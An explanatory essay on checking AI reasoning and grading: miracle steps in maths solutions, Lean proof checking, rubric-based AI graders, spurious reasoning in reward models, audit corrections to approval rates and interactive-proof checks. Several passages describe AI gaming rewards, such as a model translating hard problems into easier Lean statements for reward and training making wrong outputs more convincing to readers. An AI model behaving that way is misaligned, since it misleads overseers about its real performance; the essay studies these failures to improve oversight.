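An answer check also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often this happens with three leading models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, and physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error.

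Only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. In the others, the model corrected itself, made a false side remark or made a slip that did not affect the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question was which way a resonance frequency moves when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls. That answer is correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

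The rate can be much higher on problems chosen to provoke such errors, although it varies between models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked 32 mathematics problems on which a small model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%) relied on faulty reasoning. The researchers counted gaps in rigour too, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked a proof.

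The most troubling kind of faulty reasoning in the paper is the "miracle step", where a solution goes through confused or invalid steps and then suddenly states the correct result. The small model may have remembered the answer. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. A reward for final answers is the same whether the model recalls the answer or derives it. This model had been trained on such a reward. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it found the right answer to about 58% of the problems from a 2024 competition, but it found the right answer with sound reasoning for only 27%.

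Guessing is common elsewhere too. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the flawed solutions that people annotated contained logical fallacies or guesses.

In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning while training on questions about images. It did so in 20,600 of about 230,000 responses. These made up roughly 15% of the responses with right answers. In one, the model had to count the horses in a picture. It missed one horse and invented another behind a fence, so it still gave the right answer of four.

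### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before by fixed rules of logic. The best known is part of Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. Unless the checker has a bug, an accepted proof guarantees that the theorem follows from its stated assumptions in every case, not only those someone tested.

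In September 2026 OpenAI used Lean to check an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down. A fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The Lean code is public, so anyone can rerun the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and they could have that confidence before anyone had finished reading the argument.

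But someone still has to read the theorem to check that it states the intended claim. This theorem requires the force to stay smooth. If the formal statement had left out that condition, a proof could have produced the breakdown with an infinite force, and Lean would have accepted it. Contradictory assumptions, such as that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, are worse because anything can be validly proved from them.

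On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) warns about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem and about proofs that add their own axioms, each of which makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that a wrongly coded problem statement is more likely than a bug in Lean.

Checking the statement matters more when an AI writes it. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and then proves its own translation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A separate program checks the proof but not the translation. If a developer rewarded a model for every accepted proof, the model could get more reward by translating hard problems into easier ones.

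Lean also checks only the formal proof. OpenAI published an ordinary write-up too, and it could contain a bad step even if the formal proof is sound.

Formal proofs used to be too slow to write for most work, but AI now does much of the writing. Computational Complexity mentions that Anthropic had formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before, and that this "hardly caused a stir". Lean will remain limited by its need for exact definitions, which nobody has for a sound diagnosis or a fair reading of a contract.

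### Graders with something to compare against

Most arguments are in prose, so a person or an AI model has to grade them. AI graders that see only the problem and the proof, and grade in a single pass, tend to be too generous to weak work. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on proofs that people had given 0 to 4 points out of 7. The model often gave credit for incomplete outlines. On one set of proofs, its grade was within a point of the human grade 32% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the most common grade. It was much better at separating nearly complete proofs from the rest.

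A marking scheme removes most of this over-grading. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' grades for 435 AI-written proofs with those of several AI models. The table shows how far each model's grades were above or below the experts' on average, in points out of 7.

| Grader | Proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
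|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

A reference solution alone helped much less than a marking scheme, perhaps because a grader with only a solution still has to decide how much each missing part matters. But the experts used the same marking schemes, so part of the closer agreement comes from sharing a standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them good.

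Better grading also led to better selection. When Ma and colleagues' best grader picked one proof out of 16, its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for selection by the experts' own grades. Picking from 16 is mild optimisation, though, and rare convincing errors might be selected only from much larger sets of proofs.

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which grades proofs by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 AI models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. These figures show that it ranks models well, which is easier than grading a single proof correctly. Mistakes on individual proofs largely cancel out in an average over 30 problems, and a grader that gave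 every proof one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

AI graders had much more trouble with single proofs in a test without reference material. The best of five models put 54% of proofs in the correct one of four grade bands, compared with about 25% for guessing. ProofAutoGrader also sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions. Luong and colleagues recommend that people still check individual grades.

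Telling a grader the right final answer does little to help it find bad reasoning in solutions that reach that answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the right answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions the models flagged by 30 percentage points. The share they flagged of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers fell by 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study scored graders by averaging the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. The models averaged 80% when they had the answer, but a program that only compared final answers would have scored 89%.

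The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the models flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no answer. In over half of the cases where a model had previously found the exact error by itself, it now accepted the solution. When the supposed answer contradicted a sound solution, the models often objected to the solution, usually claiming to have found a mistake in the middle of the reasoning. An answer key with 16 faulty entries out of 99 could mislead a grader in the same way.

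A full worked solution seems to help a judge more than a final answer alone. Lu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter judge on image questions that a model had answered correctly with flawed reasoning. The judge caught 46% of the flawed responses with no reference, 50% with the final answer and 82% with a full solution. This comparison is biased towards the full solution, because the researchers built the test from responses that the same judge had already rejected when given the full solution. Their training results avoid this problem. The trained model averaged 66.7 on eight benchmarks when the judge saw full solutions during training, and 64.7 when the judge saw only final answers.

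Mang and colleagues got larger effects by rewarding solutions for meeting a rubric written for each problem, instead of for their answers alone. This cut miracle steps by 71%. The share of competition problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 27% to 63%.

### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

A judge can prefer the better reply for a reason that has little to do with why it is better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which are judges that write a justification before choosing between two replies. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice in bullet points, and the other lectures the user about the physiology of anxiety. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but does so because its bullet points are easier to scan. A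 model trained to score well with this judge could learn to write more lists without showing more sympathy.

Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose justification misses the decisive reason. On one set of human preferences, two judges picked the reply people preferred almost equally often (74.1% and 74.7%), but 40% of the first judge's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 59% of the second's. They then trained copies of the same model with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the model improved with the first judge and became much worse with the second.

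They also compared the performance of models trained with several different judges. A model's performance correlated at 0.37 with how often its judge was right, and at 0.95 with how often the judge was right for an acceptable reason. There were few judges and some were closely related, so neither figure is precise, but the difference is large.

Training one judge only on its verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of spurious verdicts from 40% to 47%. R-Align rewards the judge only if its verdict is correct and another model finds that its justification matches a reference. This raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the rate of spurious verdicts to 29%. A model trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a model trained with the verdict-only judge.

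Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference justifications and decided which justifications matched them in the benchmark, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. For most of the data, it wrote the references after being given the correct verdict, which may have other sound justifications. A judge's written justification also may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The judge could learn to give better reasons while still deciding by format, although the improvement in the trained models suggests that the verdicts changed too.

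### Correcting approval with an audit

A developer who depends on people's approval can estimate how often those people misjudge outputs and correct the overall approval rate for it. Suppose specialists with plenty of time audit 400 randomly chosen outputs and find 240 right and 160 wrong. Ordinary readers had approved 192 of the right outputs (80%) and 64 of the wrong ones (40%), or 64% of the total. The same readers then judge 10,000 outputs on new questions and approve 56%.

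If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *H* the share of right outputs that readers accept and *F* the false positive rate, overall approval is *A* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{A - F}{H - F} = \frac{0.56 - 0.40}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.40$$

Approval fell by only 8 points between the two sets of questions, but the share of right outputs fell by 20, from 60% to 40%. (Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed the same correction for imperfect disease tests in 1978.)

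With an audit of this size, the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about the two acceptance rates, so having readers judge more outputs would barely narrow the margin. It also widens as the rates get closer together, because the formula divides by their difference. In the exam study, people who saw only the AI's answers accepted right ones just 8 points more often than wrong ones. A gap that small would make the margin about five times as wide, which would make the estimate useless.

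Training on approval breaks the correction. Suppose the developer trains the model on these readers' verdicts and tests it again on the original questions, where 60% of its outputs had been right. That share stays the same, but the wrong outputs become more convincing and readers now accept 60% of them instead of 40%. Wen and colleagues reported increases of about this size. Approval rises to 72%, and the old acceptance rates give

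$$\frac{0.72 - 0.40}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.80$$

The developer would announce a 20-point improvement that had not happened. With the new false positive rate from a fresh audit, the formula would again give (0.72 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60), or 60%. The approval figures alone would not reveal the mistake unless readers accepted more than 80% of wrong outputs, at which point the outdated formula would give an impossible result above 100%.

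Someone therefore has to repeat the audit on the current model's outputs as training goes on, and again when a developer starts using best-of-n, because that changes the mix of errors readers see even if the model stays the same.

The correction works for totals but does not identify which approved outputs are wrong, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training but not to set the reward for each output. It also assumes the specialists' verdicts are correct, so any error they also miss remains in the estimate.

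### Small checks with known odds

People can also test a claim through a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates what such checks add up to when the person doing them sometimes makes mistakes. Each round depends on three numbers:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, whatever the AI says.
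- *c* is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer about a true claim.

A false claim is sure to fail if the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). A true claim is sure to pass if the AI answers adequately and the person performs the check correctly. The two bounds for each round are therefore

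$$P(\text{false claim passes}) \le 1 - c(1-q), \qquad P(\text{true claim passes}) \ge ac$$

The person accepts a claim only if it passes every round, so the bounds for each round multiply. After *n* similar rounds, a false claim is accepted with probability at most $[1 - c(1-q)]^n$ and a true one with probability at least $(ac)^n$. The bound on false claims holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything said so far.

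The paper applies this to a claimed product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The person could redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which adds up a random selection of the product's columns and compares the total with a much shorter calculation from the original matrices. A wrong product fails the check at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2.

| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
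|---|---|---|
| Five quick checks | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |
| Redoing the multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |

Suppose we want to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. The bounds guarantee both only for the quick checks. This result assumes that people perform each quick check correctly about 99.1% of the time and the full multiplication about 93.8% of the time. If they performed each quick check correctly only 95% of the time, the bound for wrong products would still be 4%, but the guarantee for right ones would drop to about 74%, because each extra check is another chance to reject a right product by mistake.

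The quick check works well because a single wrong entry shows up in at least half of all possible selections of columns. Few arguments have this property. The paper's other example is a conference schedule meant to have no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and violates one, a random check finds the problem one time in 200. Even a person who never made a mistake would need 598 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%, while checking every requirement once would take only 200. A long chain of reasoning with one bad step is more like the schedule than the matrix product, and the odds of finding the error were far worse in the debate about RSA-2048.

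Under the paper's method, the person can follow hunches in some rounds, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. This weakens the guarantee, because the person may find nothing by following a hunch.

No people took part in the paper's simulations, so the reliability figures are assumptions. Those figures would also have to hold when the AI is trying to confuse the person. The paper cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

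### Tasks that remain

For many of the tasks where developers most want human judgement, none of these methods works. Advice on whether a company should enter a new market, for example, has no answer key, and nobody can define good advice exactly enough for a proof checker. Experts could write a marking scheme, but it would mostly record which arguments they find convincing. An audit needs someone who can establish the truth given enough time, but here the truth may take years to appear or never become clear, because nobody sees what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The interactive-proof analysis excludes claims without a definite truth value.

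A reader can still check parts of such advice. A program can redo the arithmetic, and a person can look up the quoted sales figures and confirm that the cited laws exist. But two reports can pass all those checks and recommend opposite decisions, because they weigh the same facts differently. To choose between them, the reader has to decide which argument is more convincing.
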